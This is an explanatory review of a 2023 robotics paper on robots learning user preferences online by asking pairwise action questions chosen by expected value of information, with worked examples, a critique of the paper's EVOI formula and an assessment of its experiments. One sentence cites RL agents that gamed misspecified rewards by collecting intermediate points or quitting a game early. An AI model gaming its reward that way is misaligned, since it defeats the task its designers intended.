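# Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023)

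## What problem does the paper address?

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* is a robotics paper that Vivek Myers, Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University presented at the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in 2023. It deals with a robot that can already perform many versions of a task but does not know which version its user wants. They claim that the robot can find out while it is working by asking the user to choose between two actions it could take next, and by asking only when the answer is expected to improve its behaviour by more than a set amount. They also claim that a robot following this rule performs better, with fewer questions, than robots that ask at random or whenever they are uncertain.

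Each question is an action query, in which the user compares two actions, or two short sequences of actions, that the robot could take in its current state. The user never has to compare two whole robot movements, as in a trajectory query, which is more common in research on learning from comparisons. The two kinds of query are easy to confuse because both offer a choice between A and B.

### A car behind a slower car

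Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh give the example of a car on a crowded simulated highway. It is in the leftmost lane behind a slower vehicle, driving below its desired speed. It can stay in its lane and slow down, or move one lane to the right and try to overtake. A user with an aggressive driving style may prefer to overtake, while a less aggressive one would probably rather slow down. The car has no information yet about its user's driving style.

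The terms for describing such a problem come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns behaviour by trial and error from numerical rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions, and the highway case illustrates each one.

A state is the situation at one moment. By default, the driving simulator that Myers and colleagues used represents a state as a table of positions and speeds, with one row for the car itself and one for each of several nearby vehicles (Farama, *Observations*). An action is what the car does next, and the car has five options: shift left, shift right, go slower, go faster, or idle. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

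A reward function scores how good each state or action is for the task. The simulator comes with one, which Farama's *Highway* lists in full. A collision subtracts 1 point. Driving at 30 metres per second adds 0.4, falling linearly to 0 at 20. Being in the rightmost lane adds 0.1, and changing lanes scores 0. A car driving at 25 metres per second in the rightmost lane therefore gets 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 at that step, before the simulator rescales the total. Under these scores, the car in the example should move right and overtake whenever it can do so safely. With a large enough penalty on lane changes, it should stay behind the slower vehicle. Myers and colleagues created their driving tasks in a similar way, by varying the preferred lane, the attitude to lane changes, the speed range, the acceleration and the following distance.

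Rewards arrive step by step, and a good decision has to look further ahead. Moving right may gain nothing in the first second and pay off over the next ten. The Q-value of an action captures this: it is the total future reward expected from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a; ω) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where s is the current state, a is the action, and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the driving experiments it was 0.8, so a reward five steps away counted for about a third of an immediate one. Once a robot has accurate Q-values for a task, choosing well is simple: it compares the five numbers and takes the action with the largest.

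The remaining symbol, ω, is the task vector, the hidden quantity that determines the reward function. On the highway, it represents a driving style. In another experiment, where a robot arm pushes an object across a table, it represents where the user wants the object to end up. Choosing an action is difficult for the car because the same action in the same state has different Q-values under different task vectors. For example, "shift right" has the highest Q-value for one ω, while "slower" has the highest for another.

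The robot doesn't know ω, so it keeps a list of probabilities, one for each driving style. The starting list is called the prior. If the designers know how common each style is, they can base the prior on that; otherwise Myers and colleagues give every sampled task the same probability, which for a set of 100 styles means 1% each. When the user answers a question, the robot multiplies the probability of each style by the chance that a user with that style would have given that answer, then rescales the list so that it adds up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the new list is called the posterior. If the user chooses overtaking, the aggressive styles become more probable and the cautious ones less so. No style's probability falls to zero, because the method allows for people sometimes picking the option they like less.

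### Why learn the reward from comparisons?

It is notoriously hard for the designers to write the right reward function themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what a suitable function would look like for a household robot or a car in busy city traffic. They also list cases in which a plausible function went wrong, such as agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal or left a game early to avoid losing points. The highway car adds a further obstacle, since a function that suits one user will be wrong for the next, so the missing information has to come from the person in the car.

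One way to get it is by demonstration. The user drives, and an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the driving. For driving style, this assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, with 15 people in a driving simulator. The participants first drove a test track. In a later session, they rode through parts of it as passengers in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's, and their own, which the researchers had disguised. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the participant's own driving. The difference was also significant in two individual tasks, one of which was close to the highway example, with a slow car ahead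 forcing a lane change while another vehicle came up fast in the next lane.

On each task, at least 80% of participants preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but roughly half or more misidentified which style that was. A car that faithfully copied the driving of someone who made this mistake would not drive the way they prefer.

The sample was small and consisted of students, and later work has not settled the matter. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) describe the research as inconclusive, with some studies finding that drivers like automation that drives as they do and others finding that they want a more defensive style. Their system learns from the moments when drivers override it. Like Myers and colleagues, they assume that the best time to learn how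 somebody wants to be driven is while the machine is driving them.

Demonstrations also take physical effort, particularly when someone has to guide a robot arm by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared workload ratings from 12 people who answered trajectory queries with ratings from 12 others who gave corrective demonstrations by moving the arm. Mean physical demand was 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for the queries, at 17.4 against 24.2, but the difference was not statistically significant with groups of this size. Most of it disappeared when the researchers left out physical demand. There is therefore good evidence that comparisons take less physical effort, but it is much less clear whether they take less mental effort.

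Giving a numerical score requires no physical skill either. The user could watch the car slow down and rate the decision 4 out of 10. But the meaning of a 4 depends on what the user is mentally comparing the action with, which can change during a drive. In a comparison, the user sees both options. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that comparisons are generally easier to supply than ratings and suffer less from bias and inconsistency. Other papers are more cautious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an influential paper that trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from human choices between short video clips, found comparisons easier "in some domains". *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats the greater ease of comparisons as an assumption behind their popularity.

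Choosing between two options is easy, but the choice carries at most one bit of information. Singling out one of 100 equally likely driving styles therefore takes about seven answers from a user who never makes a mistake, and more from a real user. Methods that need many comparisons can wear people out, even if each comparison is easy. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis to compare ways an assistive robot might behave in a kitchen. Full coverage needed 153 comparisons. The participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and the paper reports severe fatigue. An ordinary questionnaire about the same preferences took just over four minutes. The study used an exhaustive list of pairs instead of selecting useful ones, so it is a poor guide to how tiring a few well-chosen comparisons would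 be.

### The gap the authors saw

By 2023 there was plenty of research on choosing comparisons so that the robot learned as much as possible from each answer. Myers and colleagues objected that these methods updated the policy only in a separate training phase. The robot gathered feedback while running its old policy, then stopped to train before starting a new run. This doesn't help the car behind the slower vehicle, which has to decide immediately.

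Other methods let the robot ask for help during the run, but mostly in the form of demonstrations. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a human supervisor takes control in risky or unfamiliar states, and after each episode the system retrains its policy on the supervisor's actions. The user therefore has to be able to do the task, which is hard when it involves moving a robot arm with many joints, and the robot still learns only between runs. Myers and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the only approach that asked simple pairwise questions online and learned from the answers.

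Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh require each question to be informative, easy to answer and asked at the right moment. The requirement on timing also means that questions should be rare.

These requirements rule out many questions on the highway. If every driving style in the posterior would have the car idle on an empty stretch of road, asking "idle or slow down?" teaches the car almost nothing. A question about following distance might teach it something but still be badly timed, if no vehicle is near enough for the answer to matter. It is worth asking the user when the car is behind the slower one, because the driving styles then lead to very different actions and the choice affects how well the drive goes. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh measure how useful a question would be by its expected value of information (EVOI), and the robot asks only when the EVOI exceeds a threshold.

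Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh chose action queries partly because they are easy to answer. A driver has no time to watch two recorded manoeuvres before the gap in the next lane closes, but can say "slow down" or "go right". The choice has drawbacks. Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare short clips nearly as fast as single states, and that the clips were significantly more helpful for learning. Comparing two actions also requires people to imagine what would follow from each, since the method assumes that they choose by Q-value, which sums rewards over future steps. This seems reasonable to expect of a user for five named driving actions, but it is harder when the options are two slightly different motions of a robot arm, as the authors acknowledge.

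### What "online" means here

"Online" in the title means while the robot is acting, with no pause for retraining. Christiano and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean that people keep supplying comparisons while the neural networks are still training. By the time a user interacts with Myers and colleagues' car, its networks have finished training.

Before the driving experiments, the authors trained 100 deep Q-networks, neural networks that output a Q-value for each available action. They trained one network for each of 100 driving tasks, for 60,000 steps each. These networks stay fixed during a drive. At each step, the robot averages their Q-values for the current state, giving more weight to tasks that are more probable under the posterior. It then either asks a question or takes the action with the highest average. An answer changes only the 100 weights in this average, which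 takes very little computation, so the user's choice can affect the next action.

"Reward learning" in this paper therefore means only working out which of the reward functions the robot has prepared for, or which mixture of them, fits its user. If a user wants something far from all 100 driving styles, the car cannot learn it from any number of answers, because answers only shift weight among existing Q-functions. The heavy training happens before the robot meets its user, so its designers have to guess in advance the range of things users might want.

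The user also has to be present. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods in which the learning system never has to wait for a person, which they regard as key to making such methods practical. In Myers and colleagues' method, the robot does have to wait, because it asks about the action it is about to take. They assume that the user answers immediately. They argue that the stakes can justify the interruption, such as when asking the driver a question might prevent an accident, but they concede that fast settings such as city driving may not leave time for a reply.

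## How does the robot decide when to ask and what to ask?

Myers and colleagues combine asking and acting in one procedure.

1. Before the robot meets its user, the designers sample a range of tasks and train Q-values for each one.
2. The robot starts with a prior over these tasks.
3. At each time step, it calculates the EVOI of each pair of actions it could ask about. Five driving actions make ten pairs.
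4. If the highest EVOI is above the query threshold c, the robot asks the user to choose between those two actions and updates its posterior with the answer. Otherwise it asks nothing.
5. It takes the action with the highest average Q-value under the posterior, then returns to step 3 in its new state.

The EVOI therefore determines when the robot asks and which question it asks. With 100 driving styles, scoring all ten pairs takes on the order of 10,000 multiplications, so the car can do it at every step.

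### How the robot interprets an answer

To predict what an answer would teach it, the robot needs a response model. Myers and colleagues assume that users tend to pick the action with the higher Q-value, and that they do so more reliably when the gap between the two is large. In symbols (Equation 1 in the paper), a user with task vector ω picks a₁ over a₂ in state s with probability

H(a₁, a₂, s, ω) = 1 / (1 + e^(β[Q(s, a₂; ω) − Q(s, a₁; ω)]))

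If the two Q-values are equal, the assumed user is equally likely to pick either action. With β = 1, this user picks the better action 73% of the time when the Q-values differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. Raising β makes the assumed user more accurate whenever the Q-values differ.

Equation 2 writes out the Bayes' rule update for any number of answers:

P(ω | answers) ∝ P(ω) × H(first answer) × H(second answer) × …

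Each H is the probability of that answer under Equation 1, and ∝ denotes the rescaling. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the person's mistakes are independent. If the robot asked the same question twice, the second answer would count as new evidence, even though a person who misjudged the options once would probably misjudge them again.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the highway car is behind the slower vehicle and considers only two kinds of user, timid and aggressive, which are equally likely. For a timid user, slowing down has a Q-value of 1 and overtaking has a Q-value of 0. For an aggressive user, slowing down has a Q-value of 0 and overtaking has a Q-value of 2. Let β be 1.

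Without asking, the car expects an average reward of 0.5 from slowing down and 1 from overtaking, so it would overtake. The table gives these averages after different answers to the question "slow down or overtake?"

| Answers so far | Probability that the user is aggressive | Average Q, slow down | Average Q, overtake | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | Overtake |
| "Overtake" | 76.6% | 0.23 | 1.53 | Overtake |
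| "Slow down" | 14.0% | 0.86 | 0.28 | Slow down |
| One of each, in either order | 34.8% | 0.65 | 0.70 | Overtake |

The EVOI is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action before it. The robot makes this comparison using average Q-values, because it has to commit to one action without knowing which kind of user it has:

EVOI(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁) × max E[Q | user picks a₁] + P(a₂) × max E[Q | user picks a₂] − max E[Q]

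E[Q] is an action's average Q-value under the posterior, and "max" takes the highest average across actions. The car assigns probability 0.575 to the answer "overtake" and 0.425 to "slow down", so the EVOI is 0.575 × 1.532 + 0.425 × 0.860 − 1, or about 0.246. The car asks because this is above c = 0.05, the threshold in the main driving simulations.

All of this gain comes from the answer "slow down", because after "overtake" the car does what it would have done anyway. After "slow down", it switches from an action worth 0.28 on average to one worth 0.86. The car assigns this answer a probability of 42.5%, and multiplying the improvement of 0.58 by 0.425 gives 0.246 again. The question would be worth 0.5 if the user never made mistakes, so the errors in this example roughly halve its value.

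Myers and colleagues took this measure from research on recommender systems, citing *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010). In that paper, a program asks a user to choose among products to find out what to recommend. The longer journal version, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), defines EVOI in the same way as the formula above. It is the expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best recommendation now.

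Viappiani and Boutilier also proved that if users answer without error, the best pair of options to let a user choose from is also the best pair to ask about. With the kind of errors in Equation 1, that pair is still close to the best question. A good question for the car therefore offers two actions that are each right for a fair share of plausible users.

The EVOI can never be negative, since the robot can always ignore the answer. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) gave a short proof using a similar argument in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, a paper on when simplified planning methods fail to gather information.

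### Asking the same question again

Suppose the user answers "overtake". The car now assigns a 76.6% probability to the user being aggressive, so it is still uncertain and could ask again. A second "overtake" would raise that probability, and "slow down" would lower it to 34.8%. Overtaking is the better action whenever the probability is above one third, so the car would overtake after either answer, and the EVOI of repeating the question is exactly 0.

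The information gain from the repeat, however, is about 0.23 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for the first question. A robot that chose questions by information gain would score the repeat about three-quarters as high as the original.

If the user's first answer is "slow down", repeating the question has some value, because a second answer of "overtake" would change the car's action. The value is small because the two actions would then have nearly equal averages, 0.70 and 0.65. The EVOI is about 0.016, which is below c, so the car slows down without asking again. The information gain is only 0.14 bits. Information gain is therefore higher for repeating the question after "overtake", while EVOI is higher for repeating it after "slow down".

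### A problem with the printed formula

Equation 3 in the paper, which is supposed to give the EVOI, differs from the definition above. It takes the maximum separately for each task and averages afterwards. In the notation used here, it reads

P(a₁) × E[max Q | user picks a₁] + P(a₂) × E[max Q | user picks a₂] − E[max Q]

This formula is zero for every question. "Max Q" is now a fixed number for each kind of user, 1 for the timid one and 2 for the aggressive one. Asking a question changes only how probable each kind of user is, and by the law of total expectation, these changes cancel out when the robot averages over the answers it might receive. In the example, the average starts at 1.5. It would rise to 1.766 after "overtake" and fall to 1.140 after "slow down". Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average to 0.575 × 1.766 + 0.425 × 1.140 = 1.5. The EVOI is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so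 a robot using this formula with any positive threshold would never ask anything.

A car that does not know its user also cannot achieve the starting value of 1.5, because it would have to slow down for timid users and overtake for aggressive ones. The tiger problem, a standard puzzle in planning research, has the same structure. In the version that Arora and colleagues use, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door earns 0, opening the other door earns 100, and listening subtracts 1 but reveals where the tiger is. The best door is worth 100 wherever the tiger is, but a player who has to guess can expect only 50. Taking the maximum for each tiger position separately gives 100 both before and after listening, so listening appears worthless. Averaging over the positions before taking the maximum gives 50 before listening and 100 after, so the information is worth 50.

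The appendix derivation begins by defining EVOI as the expected change in the average of max Q, and Equation 3 follows from that definition, so the mistake is not just a typo.

Myers and colleagues very probably meant the maximum to go outside the average. They describe EVOI in words as the "expected improvement in the expected Q value of the action taken", and their robot chooses that action by its average Q-value. The robots in their experiments also asked questions, which they could not have done if EVOI were zero and the threshold positive. The experiments therefore probably used something close to the corrected formula, although the paper does not state this.

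### Continuous actions

A robot arm can move in infinitely many directions, so the robot cannot score every pair of actions or check every action to find the best one. Instead, it scores only a fixed number of randomly drawn pairs. To find the best action for each task, it uses a second trained network, called an actor, which outputs an action directly. When the robot is not asking a question, it performs the average of the actions that the actor proposes for the different tasks, weighted by the posterior.

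These changes do not fix the problem with Equation 3. The printed formula uses the best action for each task, which the actor provides, but the corrected formula uses the single action with the highest average Q-value across tasks. A robot could approximate that action by averaging the Q-values of each proposed action across tasks and choosing the one with the highest average, but the paper does not describe this step.

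Averaging actions can also produce an action that suits none of the plausible goals. If half of them require a push to the left and half a push to the right, the average is no sideways push. The proof that EVOI cannot be negative assumes that the robot takes the best action for its current beliefs, so the proof does not apply when the robot averages actions. Myers and colleagues leave the effect of these approximations to future theoretical work.

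### Setting β and c

The designers choose β and c in advance, and the robot does not adjust them to its user. Myers and colleagues pick a β that suits the scale of the rewards and reflects how well they think people can judge Q-values.

A poor choice of β can stop the robot from asking useful questions. At β = 0.1, even the first question in the highway example has an EVOI of 0, because the car's model treats answers as so unreliable that no single one would change the car's action. At β = 10, the value used in all the paper's experiments, the first question has an EVOI of almost 0.5, but the model gives a timid user only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of saying "overtake" by mistake. If that happened, the EVOI of asking again would be about 0.00005, so the car would keep driving in the wrong style unless the answer to a different question in a later state corrected it.

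The threshold c is how much a question must be expected to improve the reward before the robot asks it. In the example, a threshold of 0.05 is one-twentieth of the reward a timid user loses if the car overtakes. Myers and colleagues choose c by trying different values in simulation, or on data saved from training, and keeping one that produces about the number of questions they want. They do not base it on a measurement of how much interruptions bother people.

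Both settings depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, they have to divide β by ten and multiply c by ten to keep the robot's behaviour the same.

### Two approximations

Even with the corrected formula, the EVOI is only an estimate. Each Q-value assumes that the robot will act perfectly for one particular task after the current action, which would require it to know the user's task by the next step. Their average is therefore too high when the tasks call for different actions later. Myers and colleagues accept this because the alternative is to retrain the policy for every posterior the robot might reach.

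Planning researchers call this shortcut QMDP. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling developed it in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995) for problems in which part of the situation is hidden from the robot. Here, the hidden part is the task vector. According to the survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), QMDP takes much less computation than a full solution but works poorly when success depends on deliberately gathering information. Myers and colleagues' robot avoids part of this weakness because it evaluates questions separately from its physical actions.

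Another survey, *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), describes QMDP alongside an even more optimistic estimate, which averages the best values for each possible hidden state. The printed Equation 3 is this more optimistic estimate. In the highway example, if p is the probability that the user is aggressive, it equals 1 + p, which is a straight line. QMDP instead gives the larger of 1 − p and 2p, which has a kink at p = 1/3. A question has value only if its possible answers can move p to different sides of the kink.

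The other approximation is pessimistic because the robot calculates a question's EVOI as if it were the last question of the run. The robot can therefore miss cases in which two answers together would change its action but one would not. After the user has said "overtake" once, repeating the question has an EVOI of 0. But two more answers of "slow down" would change the car's action, so the option of asking twice more is worth about 0.10. The car would need the second question only if the first answer was "slow down", so it would ask 1.26 questions on average. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, the average total penalty is about 0.06. Planning two questions ahead would therefore be worthwhile here, at least if the user's mistakes are independent.

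### Do the two errors cancel out?

Myers and colleagues suggest that the optimism and the pessimism may offset each other. Q-values are too high when the tasks will call for different actions later, but the robot is also likely to ask a question in those situations. The answer will resolve much of the uncertainty, so the optimistic estimate may not be far wrong. They offer this intuition without proof, and add that average Q-values worked well in their experiments.

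The highway example partly supports the idea. Suppose that one step earlier, the car can either change lanes early, which is worth 1.3 to both kinds of user, or continue until it is behind the slower vehicle. Ignoring discounting, QMDP values continuing at 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, but its true value is 1 if the car asks no questions. Asking after the car is behind the slower vehicle raises the true value to 1.246, which closes about half of the gap to QMDP's estimate. The car still makes the wrong choice, because it continues when changing lanes early is worth 1.3. Asking at the earlier point would not help, because neither answer would bring the QMDP estimate below 1.3.

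How much of the error disappears depends on β and c. At β = 10, asking a question while the car is behind the slower vehicle would remove almost all of the error. If c were above 0.246, the car would not ask there, and the whole error would remain.

In other cases, optimism makes the robot ask too little. Suppose the car faces 20 small choices in a row, and knowing the user's driving style would improve each one by 0.04. One reliable answer at the start would improve all 20, for a total gain of 0.8, or about 0.2 with the discount factor of 0.8 from the driving experiments. But the Q-values are calculated as if the car will know the driving style from the next step anyway, so the EVOI includes only the 0.04 improvement to the current choice. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the car never asks and remains uncertain about the driving style for the whole drive.

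The designers can partly compensate by lowering c until the robot asks often enough. This may be one reason the method can work well in practice even if the errors do not cancel, but with a lower threshold the robot also asks questions that matter for only one small choice. Myers and colleagues list the interaction between the two errors, and the choice of β and c, among the questions that still need theoretical analysis.

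## What did the experiments show?

Myers and colleagues tested their method on a grid game, a simulated highway and a robot arm that pushes an object. In one of the highway experiments, 22 people answered the robot's questions. In the other experiments, a program with access to the hidden task vector simulated the user.

### The two baselines

The researchers compared the EVOI method with two simpler ways of deciding when to ask the user, called Random and Uncertainty. With Random, the robot has the same chance of asking at every step. With Uncertainty, it asks when the variance of the best action's Q-value across the tasks that are still plausible (the posterior) is above a threshold. This rule resembles one that ThriftyDAgger uses to decide when a human should take over. With either baseline, a robot that has a fixed list of actions asks the user to choose between the two with the highest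 average Q-values.

Variance can be high even when an answer would be useless. Suppose the highway car is on an empty road and there are two equally likely kinds of user. Idling is the best action for both, but it is worth 1 to one kind and 9 to the other. The variance is 16, but the EVOI is 0 because no answer could change what the car does. In the earlier example of the car behind a slower vehicle, the variance for overtaking is only 1, but the question has an EVOI of 0.246. The Uncertainty method would therefore favor asking on the empty road over asking in traffic.

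The baselines also differ from the EVOI method in what they ask, since the EVOI method can ask about any of the ten pairs of driving actions. Myers and colleagues did not test a hybrid, such as a robot that asks when the EVOI is high but always offers the top two actions. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the benefit comes from better timing and how much from better options.

### Finding a hidden goal on a grid

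In GridWorld, a simulated robot starts in the corner of a grid and has to reach a goal it cannot see, which is equally likely to be on any empty square. The robot can turn left, turn right or move forward, and has 50 steps. Myers and colleagues used three layouts: an empty 8×8 grid, an 8×8 maze of walls and lava, and a 15×15 grid divided into rooms by walls and lava. Stepping into lava ends the run. The problem is small enough to solve without neural networks, so they calculated the Q-values directly, with a discount factor of 0.99.

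A robot that asks more questions will usually score higher, so the researchers ran each method at many settings and plotted its average score against its average number of questions. For the EVOI method, they raised c from 0.0001 to 0.1 in steps of 5%, about 140 settings in all. The resulting curves, called Pareto frontiers, show each method's score for a given number of questions. The EVOI method generally had the highest score.

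The threshold c had a similar effect in all three layouts. Once it fell below about 0.0012, the average score passed 0.5 and the robot asked between 5 and 10 questions per run. A designer could therefore choose c on one layout and reuse it on another, but not on a different kind of task. In their main experiments, the researchers used thresholds of 0.05 on the highway and 0.03 with the robot arm, which are at least 25 times as high as 0.0012. They don't explain the scale of the score, so a score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean a 50% success rate.

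Identifying the goal outright would take roughly five to ten questions. An 8×8 grid has at most 64 possible goals, which six error-free answers could narrow down to one. The 15×15 grid would need eight. The robot has to end up on exactly the right square, so there is little room to save questions in this game.

Uncertainty did significantly worse than Random on the grid. Myers and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the robot can reach every goal, so the Q-values are similar for all of them. If reaching the goal earns 1 point, for example, a goal 5 moves away is worth 0.95 and a goal 15 moves away is worth 0.86. The variance then mostly reflects differences in distance rather than whether the robot is at a junction where it needs to know which way to turn. Second, Uncertainty follows a fixed rule. If the robot gets stuck where the variance is below the threshold, it will never ask for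 the answer it needs, whereas Random will eventually ask. EVOI also follows a fixed rule, so it could get stuck in the same way if c were too high.

### Driving with simulated users

Besides the car's own 100 networks, the researchers trained test networks for another 487 randomly generated driving tasks. Each test network simulated a user with a different driving style, so the car had to serve users whose exact preferences were not in its collection.

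In the main comparison, the EVOI method used c = 0.05, Random had a 20% chance of asking at each step, and Uncertainty asked when the variance exceeded 46. Myers and colleagues chose these settings so that the three methods would ask similar numbers of questions. The EVOI method asked slightly fewer than either baseline and had a significantly higher average score. The researchers then ran each method at five settings, with c between 0.002 and 1.25 for EVOI, and the EVOI method again scored higher across different numbers of questions. This second comparison is better evidence because it depends less on how they tuned each method.

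The Uncertainty threshold, a variance of 46, indicates the rough scale of the rewards. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.8, so a c of 0.05 is less than 1% of that spread. Some of the spread probably comes from some users having higher rewards than others whatever the car does, as on the empty road. Uncertainty would waste questions on such differences.

The simulated users judged actions by their Q-values, which is exactly what the robot's response model assumes. Real people might not.

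### Driving with real users

The 22 participants took part through a website. They first stated their preferred lane and speed (between 20 and 30 metres per second), and which mattered more to them. The researchers told them to answer consistently. Each participant then answered questions during five drives with each method, in random order and without knowing which method was which. After each method, they rated their agreement with five statements on a seven-point scale.

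The last column of the table shows which baselines the EVOI method beat by a statistically significant margin, according to a test that compares each participant's results under two methods.

| Measure | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random | EVOI significantly better than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 | Uncertainty |
| Repeated questions | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 | Both |
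| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.94% | 14.7% | 11.3% | Both |
| Share of time in preferred lane | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 | Random |
| Rating: asked at important points | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 | Both |
| Rating: offered reasonable options | 4.95 | 4.82 | 3.41 | Random |
| Rating: questions intelligently timed and picked | 4.86 | 4.27 | 3.55 | Random |
| Rating: adapted to the user over time | 5.32 | 5.05 | 4.23 | Random |
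| Rating: drove as the user wanted | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 | Random |

The EVOI method had the best average on every measure. Its advantage over Random was significant on every measure except the number of questions. Its advantage over Uncertainty was significant on only one of the five ratings, so the study does not establish that people preferred the EVOI car's driving to the Uncertainty car's.

The table has 18 comparisons, and Myers and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. If the methods were all equally good, about one comparison would come out significant by chance. Chance could explain any one of the 12 significant results, but not all of them. The lane result against Random is among the weakest, with a difference of 9 percentage points and standard errors of 10 and 5 points. It also includes only participants who cared more about their lane than their speed.

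#### How often did the car ask?

The researchers don't specify whether the question counts are per drive or for all five drives. According to Farama, a drive in the simulator lasts 40 seconds by default, and the car makes one decision per second. At its 20% setting, Random would then ask about 8 questions per drive. That is close to the 8.81 in the table, so the counts are almost certainly per drive. This means the EVOI car asked questions often, about one every five seconds. Over the study, each participant answered roughly 137 questions.

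Myers and colleagues describe the posterior as built from the answers in the current run, so the car may also have started each drive without using answers from earlier ones. If so, keeping a user's answers between drives could reduce the number of questions on later drives. Myers and colleagues do not report how the number of questions changed from one drive to the next.

#### The effect of repeated questions

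A question counted as repeated if the car had asked the same one at the previous step. Repeats made up 82% of the Uncertainty car's questions, leaving fewer than two new ones per drive. The situation on the road often changes little in a second, so if an answer does not bring the variance below the threshold, the car asks the same question again. The EVOI car never repeated a question, because a second answer rarely changes the best action enough to justify asking.

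This makes Uncertainty a weak baseline. A rule against asking the same question twice in a row would have been easy to add, and most of its questions could then have been new ones. The rule might also have improved its rating for asking at important points, because people who hear the same question several times in a row are likely to find it badly timed.

Participants nevertheless rated Uncertainty's adaptation at 5.05, close to the EVOI method's 5.32. Perhaps a couple of answers are enough to learn most of what matters to a user, or perhaps the ratings poorly measure what the car learned. The speed results favour the second explanation. Uncertainty deviated more from people's preferred speeds than Random did, yet got higher ratings for adapting to the user and for driving as the user wanted. The comparison is imperfect because the speed figures cover only participants who cared more about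 speed than about their lane.

The ratings for reasonable options suggest that timing matters a lot. Random and Uncertainty choose options by the same rule, but Uncertainty scored 1.4 points higher. A choice between slowing down and changing lanes makes sense behind a slow vehicle but seems pointless on an open road.

#### How well did the car match people's preferences?

The experiment did not include a car that asked no questions, which would have been a useful comparison, but a rough calculation can stand in for one. If people's preferred speeds were spread evenly between 20 and 30 metres per second, a car that always drove at 25 would deviate from them by about 10% on average. Both baselines did worse, and the EVOI method did only slightly better, at 7.94%. Other traffic limits how closely any car can match a preferred speed, so these figures may understate how much the methods learned.

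The lane results look better. With all three methods, the car was in the user's preferred lane about half the time. A car that ignored its user would be there about a quarter of the time, given the simulator's default of four lanes.

Both measures depend on what participants said they wanted beforehand. This gives the researchers a clear target, but people who state a preference and are told to stick to it probably answer more consistently than a passenger normally would. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Sadigh and three colleagues also began by having participants rank what mattered to them. At the end, they added a more direct test. They showed participants two trajectories, each optimised for the reward function that one method had learned, and had them rate which better matched their preferences. A similar test would have helped here, because participants would not have had to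 remember how each set of drives felt.

### Pushing an object with a robot arm

In the third setting, a simulated Fetch robot pushes a block to a target position on a table, and only the user knows the target. The robot can move its gripper in any direction, so there is no clear second-best action to offer. The Random baseline therefore asks about two random actions, and the Uncertainty baseline picks the actions that would most reduce its uncertainty about the Q-value of the robot's next move. With c at 0.03, the EVOI method asked significantly fewer questions and scored significantly higher than both baselines. It also did better when Myers and colleagues ran each method at five settings.

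All the answers came from a simulated user, which can answer by comparing two Q-values. A person would have found the questions much harder, because they involve choosing the better of two tiny gripper movements. According to Farama Foundation's *Push*, the simulator's documentation, each action lasts one twenty-fifth of a second and a run has 50 steps by default, or two seconds of movement. Random had a 25% chance of asking at each step, so it would ask about 12 or 13 questions in those two seconds.

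According to the Farama Foundation, a driving action, by contrast, changes the car's target lane or speed, and a separate controller handles the steering and acceleration. For robot arms, Myers and colleagues suggest showing the user a simulation of both options. They also suggest comparing short sequences of actions, which would be easier to tell apart than single actions. They did not test either idea with people using the arm.

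The researchers also ran the method on a real Fetch arm, which pushed a yellow cup to a square of blue tape, but the test was limited. The user was still simulated, and the policies needed the object's position at every moment, so the researchers tracked it in the simulator. They then transferred the movements to the real arm as waypoints, a series of positions for it to pass through.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) also report the real arm's success only for starting positions from which the method had already succeeded in simulation. Neither the paper nor its project website gives a success rate or the number of attempts. The demonstration shows that a real arm can carry out some of the movements the method produces, but it provides no evidence about how well the robot learns from a person standing beside it.

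### Does the method need fewer answers?

The experiments support the claim that the EVOI method learns more from each answer than these two baselines. They can't show that it is better than the best alternatives, because the researchers did not test any of them.

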